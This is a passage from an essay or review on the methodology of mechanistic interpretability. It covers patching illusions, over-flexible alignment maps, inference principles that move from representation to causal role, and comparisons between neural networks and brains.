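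In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. A researcher who relied on that definition could therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. These objections concern how to define the problem and how often it occurs, but a dormant route remains possible. Makelov and colleagues do not reject patching, and they explore what further evidence would show that a patched direction is the one the network uses.

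### Maps that fit too many hypotheses

An alignment search can also succeed too easily. Suppose a layer holds the digits x, y and z in separate units, and the output adds them in a single step. A researcher who believes the network adds x and y first can describe the layer by the coordinates (x + y, y, z), which are (3, 2, 3) for the input (1, 2, 3). Replacing the first coordinate with 9, its value for the source input (4, 5, 6), gives (9, 2, 3), which means that the units hold 7, 2 and 3. The output is 12, as the hypothesis predicts.

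The network passes this test on every pair of inputs. When the test uses other coordinates, the network also passes for the hypotheses that it adds y and z first or x and z first. The test therefore cannot identify the order of the steps, and this network has no such order.

The map from units to coordinates is linear in this example. Grant and colleagues summarise an argument by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, under some further assumptions, researchers could use a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map to align any algorithm with a neural network. Such a map could in effect work out the input from the activations, run the hypothesised algorithm itself and convert the result back into activations. A powerful decoder raises the same problem, because it may perform the computation itself.

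Restricting the map to linear combinations helps, but the example shows that it isn't always enough. Researchers can also repeat the test on a network that has not learned the task, as Geiger and colleagues did with a version of BERT that had no task training.

### From "represented" to a causal role

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare the history of these problems in neuroscience and in research on artificial networks, and derive principles for moving from one kind of claim to the next. These principles all assume that every result depends on how researchers measure it. The result of an ablation, for example, can depend on whether they set a component's activity to zero or to its average.

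Researchers should treat the level they study, whether single units, directions or larger circuits, as a hypothesis. They tend to assume that a phenomenon is organised at the level their method examines. In the prefrontal cortex, however, task variables can still be decoded from the population after researchers exclude the individually selective neurons.

The next two principles distinguish information a system represents from information it uses, and a causal effect from a *causal role*. To show that a system uses information, researchers must change that information and check whether later activity or behaviour changes as expected. To show a part's causal role, they must identify the operation it performs. In the GPT-2 study, ablation showed that a name feature affects the answer, but the feature might do this by holding the name in memory, raising the name's score directly or suppressing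 the competing name. To distinguish these possibilities, Hu and colleagues recommend predicting where and when an effect should appear, and which quantities should and should not change.

The effect of an intervention can understate or overstate a component's role. Self-repair in language models makes an attention head look less important than it is. Songbirds lost their song when researchers suddenly silenced a brain area but recovered after a lesion there, so the silencing had made the area look more important than it was.

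Interventions can also test how parts of a system depend on one another, as Li and colleagues (2016) showed in mice. Before a delayed movement, neural activity in a frontal motor area of both hemispheres predicts the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the silencing. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not return before the delay ended. Each side can apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment would have shown alone.

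Finally, researchers should look for what stays the same across networks and conditions, and reconsider their choice of object if it proves unstable. For example, separately trained sparse autoencoders may find different individual features that span much the same set of directions.

Hu and colleagues do not say how strong the evidence must be at each step, so their principles are more useful for finding the gap in an argument than for deciding whether an experiment has closed it.

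### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

Researchers have complete access to an artificial network. Geiger and colleagues describe networks as "completely closed and controlled systems", with no unobserved causes. In the earlier two-unit example, a researcher who recorded only r₁ could not have known that r₂ was driving the choice. In a network, the researcher can read r₂, change it and inspect the weight connecting it to the output. They can also retrain the network under different conditions, as Leavitt and Morcos did, whereas nobody can raise an animal whose neurons cannot become selective.

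Researchers can also repeat a network's computation exactly. Truong ran the same stretch of training twice from several starting points and required the two results to be identical bit for bit. An animal never receives the same input in the same internal state twice, so researchers have to compare averages over many trials.

In the two-unit example, when the choice depended on both units equally, detecting the drop in accuracy from silencing one would have taken about 12,500 trials per condition. Silencing it changed the choice on 6.1 per cent of trials, but the effects on accuracy mostly cancelled because some changes turned errors into correct answers. If the researcher could rerun each trial with identical noise, they would see about six changed choices in 100 trials, all caused by the silencing.

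A network's weights normally stay fixed during a test, whereas an animal's brain can adapt to a perturbation. With fixed weights, a language model can self-repair only through computations it could already perform, and any self-repair is complete by the time the model produces its output. The researcher can also restore the original activations and test the same network again, while an animal may carry what it learned during one inactivation into the next.
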